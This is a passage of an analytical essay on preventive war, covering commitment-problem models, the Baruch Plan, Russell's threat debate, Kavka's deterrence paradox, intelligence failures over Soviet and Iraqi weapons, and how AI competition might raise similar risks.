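The table understates the danger of a smaller shift in power. If B's new strength lasts for more than three further periods, and the costs of war last as long, A does better to attack even when its chance of winning falls only to 0.5, because its small losses from peace in each period add up. But if war costs 0.5 per period, peace is better for A however long the shift lasts.

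Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that large, rapid shifts in power also explain some wars that look quite different. States sometimes bargain over things that affect who would win a later war, such as Czechoslovakia's territory in 1938, so a concession strengthens the other side and leads to further demands. A weapons programme is an extreme example, because a rival that keeps its laboratories may later be able to demand almost anything.

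Powell also describes a motive for war that can arise even if neither side is falling behind. A state in an arms race may decide that paying for enough forces to deter its rival forever would cost more than a war to remove the threat.

These calculations explain why a government might attack, but they do not justify an attack. They treat each state as a single player, although the people who decide on a war rarely bear most of the harm it causes.

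### When one side cannot see the other arming

The example took B's weapon as given, but governments choose whether to build weapons. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro modelled this choice in *Known Unknowns* (2014). If A can see everything B does and would gain by attacking before the weapon is ready, B has no reason to start building it. The threat of preventive war then keeps the peace without A having to attack.

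If A can't see whether B is arming, B may try to finish the weapon in secret. A knows this and may attack on inconclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro found that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to start them against countries that are *not* arming. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

The worked example shows why A might attack on weak evidence. Suppose that in peacetime A and B share equally what they save by not fighting. A then gets 0.8 per period while it is stronger, and 0.2 once B has the weapon. Peace is worth 1.6 to A if B is not arming and 1.0 if it is, while war is worth 1.4 either way. A therefore does better to attack if it thinks the chance that B is arming is more than one in three, so it could attack even while believing that B is probably not arming. If war cost only 0.05 per period, a chance of one in six would be enough.

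In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger from AI may be a long period before AGI in which states don't know what their rivals can do. She suggests that a faster, more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage, who writes about AI policy in the same collection, thinks speed is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety. He also warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believes a rival will soon be able to neutralise its deterrent. Debs and Monteiro's model supports Kreps on transparency. But the original example is a reason to doubt her about speed, since A attacked because its position was about to worsen sharply.

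Better information doesn't always prevent war. Powell points out that British leaders became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as they learned more about Hitler, because they realised they could not accept what he wanted.

### The Baruch Plan

Inspection is the obvious way to let A see what B is doing. The Baruch Plan of 1946, which Russell wanted to impose by threats, was the first serious attempt to apply inspection to nuclear weapons. It grew out of a report by a committee under two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. Their advisers doubted that inspectors could catch every diversion of uranium from peaceful plants to bombs, so they proposed that an international authority own or run all the dangerous plants. The discovery of any other plant would then be a warning.

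Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could veto them. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working and hand over its materials and knowledge in stages. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then agree on controls. He also wanted to keep the veto. In December 1946 the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement.

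The commitment problem helps explain the deadlock. As Einstein noted, Baruch's plan made its demands on the Soviet Union first. Even if the Americans had later given up every bomb, their scientists would still have known how to make more. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its arsenal before it could check whether the Soviet Union was building one. Smaller steps might have reduced what each side risked at any moment, but one side would still have had to go first.

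The veto raised a similar difficulty. The Soviet Union could have used it to block punishment for breaking the agreement, but removing it would have allowed a majority friendly to the United States to declare the Soviet Union a violator and authorise a war against it.

A better timetable might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and he probably trusted a Soviet bomb more than any American promise.

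### Promises by the stronger side

A rising state can also avoid preventive war by making its promises believable. Some people think that a country with AI far ahead of its rivals could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", which would let it get its way in every important area and keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that this is possible, but they fear that rivals might attack to prevent it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, they consider how the United States, if it were about to build such AI, could convince other countries that it would never use this advantage to threaten their survival.

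In what they call the power shift problem, a penalty that looks heavy today may be trivial to a country that has become immensely rich and strong. In the type shift problem, leaders who are sincere today may lose office, or change their minds once they could dominate the world.

Spending money now to show goodwill does little to solve either problem. An aggressive government would spend it too, because it has even more to gain from avoiding an attack until it is ready. Public promises are somewhat better, since breaking them damages a country's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy if the country benefited, and foreign governments might no longer be able to.

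Patell and Guest are more hopeful about putting assets in escrow, which the United States would get back only if it kept its promise. In the first version of the worked example, A has no reason to attack if it gets all of today's prize and at least 0.4 tomorrow. B must therefore promise to take at most 0.6 tomorrow, although its new strength would let it demand up to 0.9. A deposit worth more than 0.3 to B would make that promise credible. Patell and Guest recognise that the deposit would have to be enormous for a decisive strategic advantage. It would also need a custodian whom the United States could not overpower, which seems at least as hard to arrange.

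The United States could also try to make domination impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents developers use to define how their systems should behave. But developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and innocent research could still produce new weapons. Rivals would also have to confirm that the United States had no secret systems, perhaps by tracking large amounts of its computing power. The Soviet Union rejected this sort of intrusion in 1946.

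These measures look weak if rivals are certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and abuse it. Patell and Guest point out that real governments would probably be much less sure, so a little reassurance might be enough. The example supports this, since A can do better from peace than from war if B offers A the whole of today's prize and A sees more than a one-in-six chance that B's weapon will not work.

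In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon gives nuclear-armed states a reason for this sort of doubt. He argues that AGI will not provide a reliable way to destroy a well-protected nuclear arsenal or a perfect defence against one. Nobody could test such a complicated attack under real conditions, and defenders could use decoys, disconnect their systems from networks or find other ways to deliver their weapons.

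If Fearon is right, AGI would shift power less than many people fear, and a preventive war against a nuclear-armed leader would be extremely destructive. Both points make peace more likely, but only if rivals believe them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that commitment problems still create a significant risk of war before any state builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The leading state could reduce this risk by leaving its rivals' nuclear forces secure. Patell and Guest note that the United States sometimes made a similar choice in the Cold War, when it designed its own nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a war.

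### Was Russell's threat a call for war?

When inspection and reassurance fail, a government may turn to threats. In Debs and Monteiro's model, threatening preventive war can stop a rival from acquiring the weapon without a war being fought. Russell hoped for the same result when he proposed threatening the Soviet Union. Scholars disagree about whether his proposal amounted to advocating war.

The philosopher David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, argues that Russell did not. He compares Russell to a police officer who warns a suspect that he could face the death penalty unless he confesses. Unlike a prosecutor who seeks the death penalty, the officer wants a confession, not an execution. Russell likewise wanted the USSR to agree to international control of atomic energy, and it could avoid war by doing so.

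Ray Perkins thinks it matters a great deal whether Russell expected the Soviets to agree. From 1945 to 1947 Russell publicly recommended war unless they accepted international controls, and he usually said they would probably accept. In his 1948 letter to Marseille he recommended the same policy but expected them to refuse. Perkins considers that letter morally equivalent to a plain call for war. He suspects Russell later blurred his account of it to protect his standing as a peace campaigner, whereas Blitz thinks Russell was only confused.

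In *Russell and Preventive War*, a short reply to Blitz, Perkins complains that Blitz made Russell's policy sound too mild. Blitz had written that the West should "conditionally threaten war" if the Soviets refused, as if the Soviets would face nothing worse than a threat. But Russell meant to carry out the threat. In December 1947 he suggested telling Moscow that "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you". In 1959 he told a BBC interviewer that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

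In *Reply to Ray Perkins on Russell's Conditional Threat of War*, Blitz changes his wording slightly but defends the distinction. He thinks a government should first decide whether the rival has broken the condition and then decide separately whether to fight, because circumstances may have changed in the meantime. He compares Russell's policy to the American ultimatum to Afghanistan in 2001. The Taliban could in theory have avoided war by handing over the leaders of al-Qaeda and dismantling its bases, whereas Iraq could do nothing to avoid the invasion of 2003.

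The comparison is too kind to Russell, because al-Qaeda had already attacked the United States, while the Soviet Union had only refused to accept a plan. Russell did offer Moscow a way out, as Blitz says, but his reason for war was closer to the one for invading Iraq. A second decision is a sensible safeguard, but it weakens the threat, because a rival that knows about it can refuse and hope the other side will reconsider. Perkins seems right on the main question. Someone who sincerely says the West should fight unless the Soviets agree is advocating war if they refuse.

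It is less clear how much Russell's optimism excuses him. Douglas Lackey (1996), in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, imagines a serial killer who has resolved to murder the next girl he meets in a pink polka-dot dress. Lackey argues that the killer is no less wicked for thinking he has only a 5 per cent chance of meeting one. Perkins (1996), in *Response to Lackey on "Conditional Preventive War"*, replies that a killer who thought the chance was 95 per cent would be worse, at least if killers who expected a 5 per cent chance would have given up the plan at 95 per cent.

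Lackey also argues, without relying on this strange example, that people who make deadly threats have a duty to find out how likely the threats are to work, and that Russell knew very little about how Moscow would respond. Perkins says that Russell had good reason to hope because the war had devastated the Soviet Union and only the West had the bomb. These facts suggested that the Soviets would fear a war, but they were hardly enough to predict that Moscow would give in.

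Russell knew even less about how long the policy would remain possible. On 3 September 1949, he again urged the West to insist on international control, "even to the point of war, if necessary". The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb five days earlier, but the West did not yet know.

### Kavka's paradox

Lackey's argument relies on the Wrongful Intentions Principle, which holds that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. A man who plans a murder is no better a person if his intended victim dies of a heart attack first. The principle also seems to cover conditional plans, such as the one Grisez's terrorist makes.

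In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Gregory Kavka (1978) argued that the principle fails in some cases of deterrence. He imagined a country that can prevent a devastating nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. It has to mean the threat, because spies or leaks would probably expose a bluff. But the country knows that retaliation would be wrong, since it would kill millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race.

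The country's intention will very probably prevent the attack without hurting anyone. Kavka assumed that when a huge and unjust harm is at stake, people should do whatever has the best expected results, as long as there is only a small risk that they will do something inherently evil. He concluded that the country would be right to form the intention, though wrong to act on it.

This sounds absurd because people usually judge an intention by the act it leads to. But an intention to retaliate can deter others from attacking, and if it does, there is never an occasion to act on it. The person who forms the intention may have no desire to retaliate and may be horrified by the idea.

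Kavka also argued that a rational and morally good leader can't sincerely intend to retaliate, because she knows that she will have conclusive reasons not to. To form the intention, she would have to make herself a worse person, for example through re-education that made her care more about revenge than about innocent people. She could also hand control to someone vengeful or to an automatic machine. And leaders who are already corrupt enough to retaliate might be wrong to reform themselves.

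David Gauthier argued in the 1980s that if it is rational to form such an intention, it is also rational to carry it out, though he later gave up this view as it applied to threats. David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains*, sided with Kavka but emphasised that most cases of deterrence are not paradoxical. McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, also rejected the argument that nuclear deterrence is wrong merely because it involves a wrongful intention, although he thought there were strong moral arguments against deterrence.

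Kavka seems right that the effects of an intention matter morally, but this doesn't help Russell much. Kavka's conditions include a reasonable and correct belief that the threat will very probably work, and by May 1948 Russell expected it to fail. Russell's earlier, more optimistic proposals come closer to meeting these conditions. However, Kavka wanted to deter an unprovoked nuclear attack, whereas building a weapon may never harm anyone.

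Stopping a weapons programme with threats is also harder than deterring an attack. Lackey uses the economist Thomas Schelling's term "compellance" for threats demanding that a rival act. A deterred government can pretend it never meant to attack, but one that opens its laboratories under threat visibly gives in. Kennan warned in 1947 that threats could put Soviet leaders in a position where yielding would damage them too much, even if they saw that it was sensible.

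Kavka's paradox is a problem for people who think a war would be wrong but still want the benefits of threatening it. Russell thought war would be right if the Soviets refused, so he could threaten it sincerely and did not face the paradox.

### Pacifists and threats that fail

An absolute pacifist can't sincerely threaten war. If she accepts the Wrongful Intentions Principle, she must not try to form the intention to fight. If she agrees with Kavka, she might think it right to try, but if she succeeded she would no longer be a pacifist. She could bluff, but few rivals would believe a threat from a government known for rejecting war, and the bluff would need armed forces that looked ready to fight. A contingent pacifist could sincerely threaten war only in the rare case where she thought fighting would be justified if the threat failed.

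Pacifists can still threaten to do things they consider permissible, such as cutting off trade or publishing evidence of a secret programme. But they give up the peace that, in Debs and Monteiro's model, depends on fear of attack. They have an advantage when their own country is growing stronger, because a government that rejects war gives its neighbours less reason to strike first, though the neighbours must still consider who will govern next.

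A rival may also reject a sincere threat. In the earlier illustration, an early war killed 50 million people. If a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival will reject an ultimatum, the expected death toll from issuing one is 5 million. That may seem acceptable if the alternative is a one-in-ten chance of a war that kills a billion. Once the rival has refused, however, carrying out the threat would kill the full 50 million. The refusal may also be a sign that the rival is stronger or more determined than the government thought, in which case the war could be even worse.

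Backing down would make the government's next threat less believable, so it may be tempted to fight mainly to protect its reputation. A leader in the situation Kavka describes would have conclusive moral reasons to back down, but she might no longer recognise them if she had made herself willing to retaliate.

The United States never gave Moscow the ultimatum Russell wanted, so it never had to make this choice. Lackey thinks Stalin would have believed such a threat only if Truman had publicly and irrevocably committed himself to carrying it out. That commitment would have ruled out the second decision Blitz recommends, even if Truman had learned in the meantime that the Soviet Union already had the bomb.

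## How certain one must be before striking

A government considering an attack on a weapons programme usually doesn't know whether the programme is real, how close it is to success, what the rival would do with the weapon, or what the attack would set off. Evidence on one of these questions often does little to answer the others, so a government can be quite sure that a rival is building a weapon and still have too little reason to attack.

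### The break-even condition

Suppose a catastrophe will happen with probability *p* if nobody strikes, and a strike would remove a share *r* of that risk. The share will usually be well below 100 per cent, because a rival can rebuild. There is also a probability *q* that the strike would cause an equally bad catastrophe, perhaps by starting a nuclear war.

After a strike, the original danger still has probability *p*(1 − *r*). If the two dangers are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is *p*(1 − *r*) + *q*(1 − *p*(1 − *r*)). This is lower than *p* only if

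*q* < *pr* / (1 − *p*(1 − *r*))

If *p* is 10 per cent and *r* is 30 per cent, *q* must be below about 3.2 per cent. The table gives the limit on *q* for some other values.

| Risk without a strike (*p*) | Limit on *q* if the strike removes 30% of the risk | Limit on *q* if it removes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 3.2% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 23% | 47% |

For small risks the limit is roughly *p* times *r*, so it is only as reliable as the guesses behind those two numbers. By this test, a government that puts *q* at 2 per cent and *r* at 30 per cent should strike if *p* is 10 per cent but hold back if *p* is 5 per cent, because the limit is then about 1.6 per cent. Probably no intelligence service could tell these two cases apart.

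The condition leaves out the people the strike is certain to kill. If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, then, counting only lives, killing 10 million is as bad as adding a 1 per cent chance of the catastrophe. In the example, a strike that killed 10 million people would therefore lower the limit on *q* from 3.2 to about 2.2 per cent. A strike that killed 30 million would save no lives on balance even if it had no chance of starting a wider war. Anyone who thinks killing bystanders is worse than failing to save them would set the limit even lower.

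A strike may also lead other governments to build their own weapons faster or hide them better. If this adds 3 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, it cancels the strike's entire gain in the example. The condition also leaves out the option of waiting to decide, and a government that waits may learn that there is nothing to strike.

### False alarms

Most of the suspected weapons programmes that intelligence agencies investigate are not real, so most of even a good agency's warnings can be false. If 10 of 200 suspected programmes are real, an agency that detects 90 per cent of real programmes will flag 9 of them. If it also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 190, it will raise 19 false alarms, and only 9 of its 28 warnings, or about 32 per cent, will be correct.

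The chance that a flagged programme is real is only about one in three, and it is easily confused with the 90 per cent detection rate. If a real programme carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, a flagged one carries only about a third of that, and the break-even limit on *q* falls from 3.2 per cent to about 1 per cent.

If the agency demanded stronger evidence before raising an alarm, it might wrongly flag only 2 per cent of harmless programmes but detect only 60 per cent of real ones. About 61 per cent of its warnings would then be correct, but it would miss four of the ten real programmes. *Precaution Against Terrorism* (Stern and Wiener, 2006) describes this trade-off in security policy generally, where policies that make a catastrophic surprise attack less likely tend to make a needless war more likely.

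A second source of evidence can improve both sides of the trade-off. If another test with the same error rates also flags the programme, the chance that it is real rises from 32 to 81 per cent. If the second test clears it, the chance falls back to 5 per cent. But this works only if the two tests make their mistakes independently, so further reports from the same dishonest informant would add nothing.

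### Estimates of the first Soviet bomb

American analysts in the 1940s underestimated how soon a real danger would arrive. In October 1946 the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates predicted that the Soviet Union would produce an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it considered mid-1953 the most probable date. The memorandum *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, published by Atomic Archive, gives mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date. Analysts repeated the forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. According to the National Security Archive, they repeated the mid-1953 date about three weeks after the test, three days before Truman announced the test.

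The forecasts became "more precise but less accurate" (Steury, 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*). The analysts relied heavily on pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had too little good uranium ore. They also based their timetable on the American bomb project, and so made too little allowance for Soviet espionage, captured German scientists, and the great advantage of knowing that a bomb would work.

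They had good evidence that the forecast was wrong. In January 1947 an informant reported that a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. The United States produced only 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Calcium this pure can be used to separate uranium metal from its ore, and Steury says such a quantity could have had no other purpose. In a June 1947 report, the CIA recognised that the shipments pointed to two large reactors for making plutonium, but concluded that the Soviets did not have enough ore for them. In fact the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

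The analysts trusted a theory about ore over what their informant had seen. They did better at predicting whether the Soviets would attack, which mattered more for preventive war. The CIA consistently judged that Soviet moves, however menacing, were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West. A CIA historian whom Steury quotes considers this the agency's most important contribution in those years. The agency has an interest in that verdict, but the attack never came. If the analysts had had the right date for the Soviet bomb, Russell's argument would have looked more urgent, but Soviet aggression would have been no more likely.

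### Iraq in 2003

Before the invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake. In October 2002 they jointly judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, had biological weapons and mobile laboratories for making more, and probably had up to 500 tons of chemical weapons. The WMD Commission, which President Bush appointed to find out what had gone wrong, concluded that these assessments were "all wrong". Its *Case Study* of Iraq explains why so many experts believed them.

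In November 1990 the agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been much closer than almost anyone had expected. Iraq had also used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors, so the Commission thought it reasonable to suspect that it still had something to hide. But this suspicion gradually "hardened into a presumption". In effect, analysts required proof that Iraq did *not* have the weapons. Some disregarded contrary evidence or took it as a sign that Iraq was still hiding them.

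Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes show how this worked. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. But they had exactly the same dimensions and material as the tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the new tubes were for rockets too, analysts called this a cover story. They would have taken an admission as proof of a nuclear programme, so they should have taken the denial as at least slight evidence against one.

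Almost all the agencies' information about the mobile laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. CIA analysts gave his reports too much weight because they matched what the analysts already believed. Serious doubts about him arose before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the United Nations, but nobody passed them on to Powell. The president's daily briefings made things worse, because repeated reports on the same subject looked like confirmation even when they came from one source.

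The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. The commission relied partly on the analysts' own accounts, and its finding does not cover what political leaders did with the intelligence afterwards. In Britain, Lord Butler's inquiry concluded that the government's public dossier on Iraq's weapons may have suggested "fuller and firmer intelligence" than existed, and that the dossier should not have made its claim about weapons ready within 45 minutes in the form it did (PBS, 2004).

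Better intelligence work would not have produced certainty. Only a handful of Saddam Hussein's advisers knew of some of his decisions to stop nuclear work and destroy his chemical and biological stocks, and the Commission thought that doubts would have remained even if one of them had talked. The Commission's more damaging criticism is that the agencies did not tell policymakers how weak their evidence was. A president who is told "probably", but not what evidence supports it, can't estimate *p*.

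### Proving that a weapon does not exist

When people asked where Iraq's weapons were, defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld replied, "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" (quoted in spiked's *Precaution goes to war*, 2002). Friedman's better version, in *Terrible Ifs*, is that absence of evidence *is* evidence, though not proof.

Rumsfeld's slogan that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is badly misleading after a good search, though nearly true after a poor one. A government might think a secret programme is as likely as not to exist, then send inspectors who find nothing. If they would find a real programme 90 per cent of the time, the chance that it exists falls from 50 to about 9 per cent. If they would find it only 20 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about 44 per cent.

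The slogan does harm when it shifts the burden of proof. Stern and Wiener describe how the American and British governments argued that Saddam Hussein had to show he had no banned weapons. A guilty government can meet this demand by handing its weapons over, but an innocent one has nothing to hand over, and if it destroyed its weapons without keeping good records, it may look as if it is lying. Iraq earned much of the suspicion against it by obstructing inspectors, but no amount of cooperation could have proved that every building in the country was harmless.

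Governments that negotiate limits on weapons therefore have to decide how much doubt they can accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the negotiations over a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections on the ground. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. If a country hid one test among fifty unexplained tremors and inspectors chose sites at random, three inspections would catch it 6 per cent of the time and seven would catch it 14 per cent of the time. Real inspectors would choose sites better than that, but even seven visits could not have proved that no test had taken place. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

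Daley applies this lesson to AI by imagining an agreement under which the United States and China declare every large AI training run. Inspectors could compare each country's stock of chips with logs from its data centres, and specially designed chips could certify how they had been used without revealing the training method. But each extra check may expose secrets that the other side could exploit, and protecting those secrets leaves more doubt about compliance. Better AI analysis does not remove this conflict, because it helps inspectors both detect cheating and infer things they were not meant to learn. Domestic opponents can then cite any remaining doubt to demand more access.

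Limited monitoring of this sort could still give each side useful warning, but it could not prove that a rival had no undeclared chips. A government that insists on such proof before it will refrain from attacking will never have a reason to refrain.

### When several states can strike

False alarms become more dangerous when more governments can act on them. Suppose a strike would be a mistake, ten governments could carry it out, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it necessary. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. The chance that at least one strikes is therefore about 40 per cent.

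*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this can happen even if everyone involved wants only the common good. When any member of a group can act alone, the member who most favours acting in effect decides for the group. One possible example it gives is the physicist Joseph Rotblat. In 1939 he discovered that uranium might make an enormously powerful bomb, but kept quiet about it. After war broke out, he told colleagues because he feared that Germany was working on such a bomb, and this set off the British bomb project. He later left the American project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat.

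One remedy is for each state to ask what it should believe given that the others, with similar information, have chosen not to act. Bostrom and colleagues work this out in a simple model where each agent's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error. With four agents, each should act only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation of that error above zero, whereas a lone agent could act on any positive estimate. The states could also share their evidence or take a vote. In the example with ten states, a majority of six or more would make the same mistake only about three times in a million.

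That figure is much too optimistic, because governments do not err independently. The WMD Commission notes that other major intelligence services also believed Iraq had banned weapons. If all ten states always make the same mistakes, the chance of a wrongful strike is 5 per cent instead of 40, but consulting the others does not reduce it further. A vote among the states that could carry out the strike also excludes the people who live near the target. Bostrom and colleagues raise the general problem of who should vote but do not settle it.

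States can also block action wrongly. If a strike were necessary and each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council had an independent 5 per cent chance of mistakenly vetoing it, the chance of a veto would be about 23 per cent. An advocate of force can add that the curse applies to builders too. If ten states could build a dangerous technology and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it safe, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be about 40 per cent. The curse is then a reason for some collective control over builders, but it doesn't give any one state grounds to trust its own judgment enough to bomb them.

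Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support their advice to conform. Many people who acted alone did a great deal of good, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises this concession. Its argument is a good defence of scientists and whistleblowers, since society benefits from hearing views that most experts reject. It is a much weaker defence of a government that wants to bomb another country, because people cannot undo a mistaken war the way they can rebut a mistaken publication.

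### The one per cent doctrine and precaution

In November 2001, American officials told Vice President Dick Cheney that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden in Kandahar a few weeks before the September 11 attacks. The journalist Ron Suskind describes the briefing in The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors*. According to London Review of Books' *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Cheney answered that even a one per cent chance of the scientists arming al-Qaeda called for the same response as "a certainty". Suskind called this the one per cent doctrine.

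Cheney was right that a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear attack deserves a serious response, and ABC News' *Cheney's One Percent Doctrine* points out that even smaller chances sometimes justify action. Questioning the scientists would have been worthwhile even if the chance had been far lower. But treating the danger as certain removes any limit on the response. Friedman compares the decision to buying insurance. It is worth paying about $100 to prevent a 1 per cent chance of losing $10,000, but almost $10,000 to prevent a certain loss of that amount.

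The effect on the break-even condition is even more extreme. With *p* at 1 per cent and *r* at 30 per cent, a strike lowers the total risk only if *q* is below about 0.3 per cent. If the government treats *p* as 100 per cent, any *q* below 100 per cent meets the condition. It could justify a strike that had a 90 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. But the same doctrine would also forbid the strike, because it would treat a 1 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war as a certainty too.

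The precautionary principle in environmental policy is a more respectable idea of this kind. In the form governments adopted at Rio in 1992, it holds that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions require the people behind a risky activity to prove that it is safe. Stern and Wiener argue that the Bush administration, which often criticised the principle in environmental policy, applied it to war. The administration's 2002 security strategy, as quoted by PBS (2002), held that "the greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction". London Review of Books (2004) restates Tony Blair's case for the Iraq war in much the same way.

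But starting a war is also a risky activity with irreversible effects. The stronger version of the precautionary principle would require the attacker to prove that the war was safe, which no attacker can do. Friedman, following the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argues that the principle, taken literally, forbids both acting and doing nothing. In practice, people apply it to the danger that already worries them most.

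Stern and Wiener would instead compare all the risks an action reduces with all those it creates. They want a White House office to examine security measures this way, as officials already do for environmental rules. In 2002 such an office would have worked from the same bad intelligence as everyone else, so it might not have questioned the weapons claims, but it would at least have had to estimate the losses an invasion of Iraq might bring if the claims were false.

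### Waiting until the window has closed

Advocates of early action have a good answer to demands for proof. The proof may not arrive until the rival has the weapon, when it is too late to prevent it. Bush argued in 2002 that the smoking gun might come "in the form of a mushroom cloud". This was almost literally true in the Soviet case, where the first test, in 1949, settled the argument about when the Soviets would have a bomb. Anyone who had planned to decide in 1952, shortly before the date the CIA thought most probable, would have been about three years late.

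The value of waiting depends on how quickly the opportunity to strike is disappearing and how much harm the strike would do. The flagged programme discussed earlier has a 32 per cent chance of being real. If it is real, it carries a 10 per cent risk of killing a billion people, and a strike would remove 30 per cent of that risk, saving 30 million lives in expectation. The government can strike now, or it can wait a year for a second, independent test and strike only if that test also flags the programme. Assume the weapon will not be ready for use during that year.

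| Expected deaths caused by the strike | When waiting saves more lives |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Never |
| 5 million | If the chance that the window closes within the year is below about 33% |
| 9 million | If that chance is below about 88% |

If a strike is expected to kill 1 million people, waiting is worse than striking even if the window will certainly stay open, because the second test would wrongly clear one real programme in ten. The expected deaths include those from any wider war, and a 0.5 per cent chance of a war that kills a billion people adds 5 million. So a closing window is a strong reason for a small raid that is very unlikely to start a wider war, but a much weaker reason for attacking a country that might respond with nuclear weapons.

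On the evidence available in 2002, the window was a poor argument for invading Iraq. In their October estimate, the intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before 2007 to 2009, which left several years for further checks. They also judged that Iraq already had biological weapons and probably had chemical ones, so an invasion would have come too late to prevent Iraq from getting them. Supporters of the war could reply that the agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme in 1990, but that mistake was as much a reason to distrust the agencies' other claims as to distrust the 2007 to 2009 dates.

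A government also needs evidence about how much time it has left to strike. In 1997 American analysts thought Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, but they could not tell whether that period had already begun. Because of this uncertainty, leaders could have said in any year that time was running out.

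## What attacks on weapons programmes have achieved

The break-even condition for a strike depends on *r*, the share of the danger that the strike removes, and the values of *r* used so far have been illustrative. States have attacked nuclear facilities often enough since 1942 to give a rough idea of the real values. An attack can end a programme or delay it. It can also make a government more determined to get the weapon, even if the attack delays the programme.

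### The attacks since 1942

After Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps began to collect every known attack since 1941 in which a state meant to delay another country's nuclear weapons programme. They included bombing during wars as well as surprise raids in peacetime (*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, 2012). They also collected cases in which a state seriously considered an attack but held back, because they needed these to work out what leads a government to attack. The list is probably incomplete, since some governments will have kept their discussions of a strike secret.

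Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) found that one state will rarely attack another's nuclear facilities unless the two have already fought. They also found that authoritarian governments are much more likely to be attacked than democracies. Fox and colleagues re-ran the analysis in 2020 and got the same figure for the effect of earlier conflict. This rules out an arithmetic error, but it doesn't test whether Fuhrmann and Kreps classified their cases sensibly.

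In an earlier version, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) concluded that fear of retaliation or foreign condemnation does not deter attackers, and that governments accept severe consequences if they think the rival would be dangerous enough with a bomb. The case histories in Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* fit this conclusion less well, since in some of them governments dropped plans for a strike largely because of the likely consequences. The findings are compatible if such consequences matter in particular cases but seldom outweigh a strong fear of the rival.

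The main source on the effects of attacks is Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom* (2011), which covers 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime raids delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, either because the operation failed or because the attackers did not know where the important sites were.

The Allied campaign against a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, which Fuhrmann describes, is typical of the wartime cases. The Allies thought the plant was the main bottleneck in Germany's nuclear work. British commandos failed to destroy it in 1942. In November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on it and set production back by a few months. When Germany tried to ship the heavy water out in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it. So even a single, well-known target took repeated attacks over more than a year.

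The United States had far better aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, but many bombs missed, and some nuclear plants escaped because American planners did not know about them. According to Glaser (2004), inspections after the war showed that the bombing campaign had not targeted most of Iraq's sites for weapons of mass destruction. In January 1993, while UN inspectors were working in the country, American cruise missiles hit an enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah that had survived the war largely intact. Fuhrmann thinks this raid significantly curtailed one of Iraq's methods of enriching uranium.

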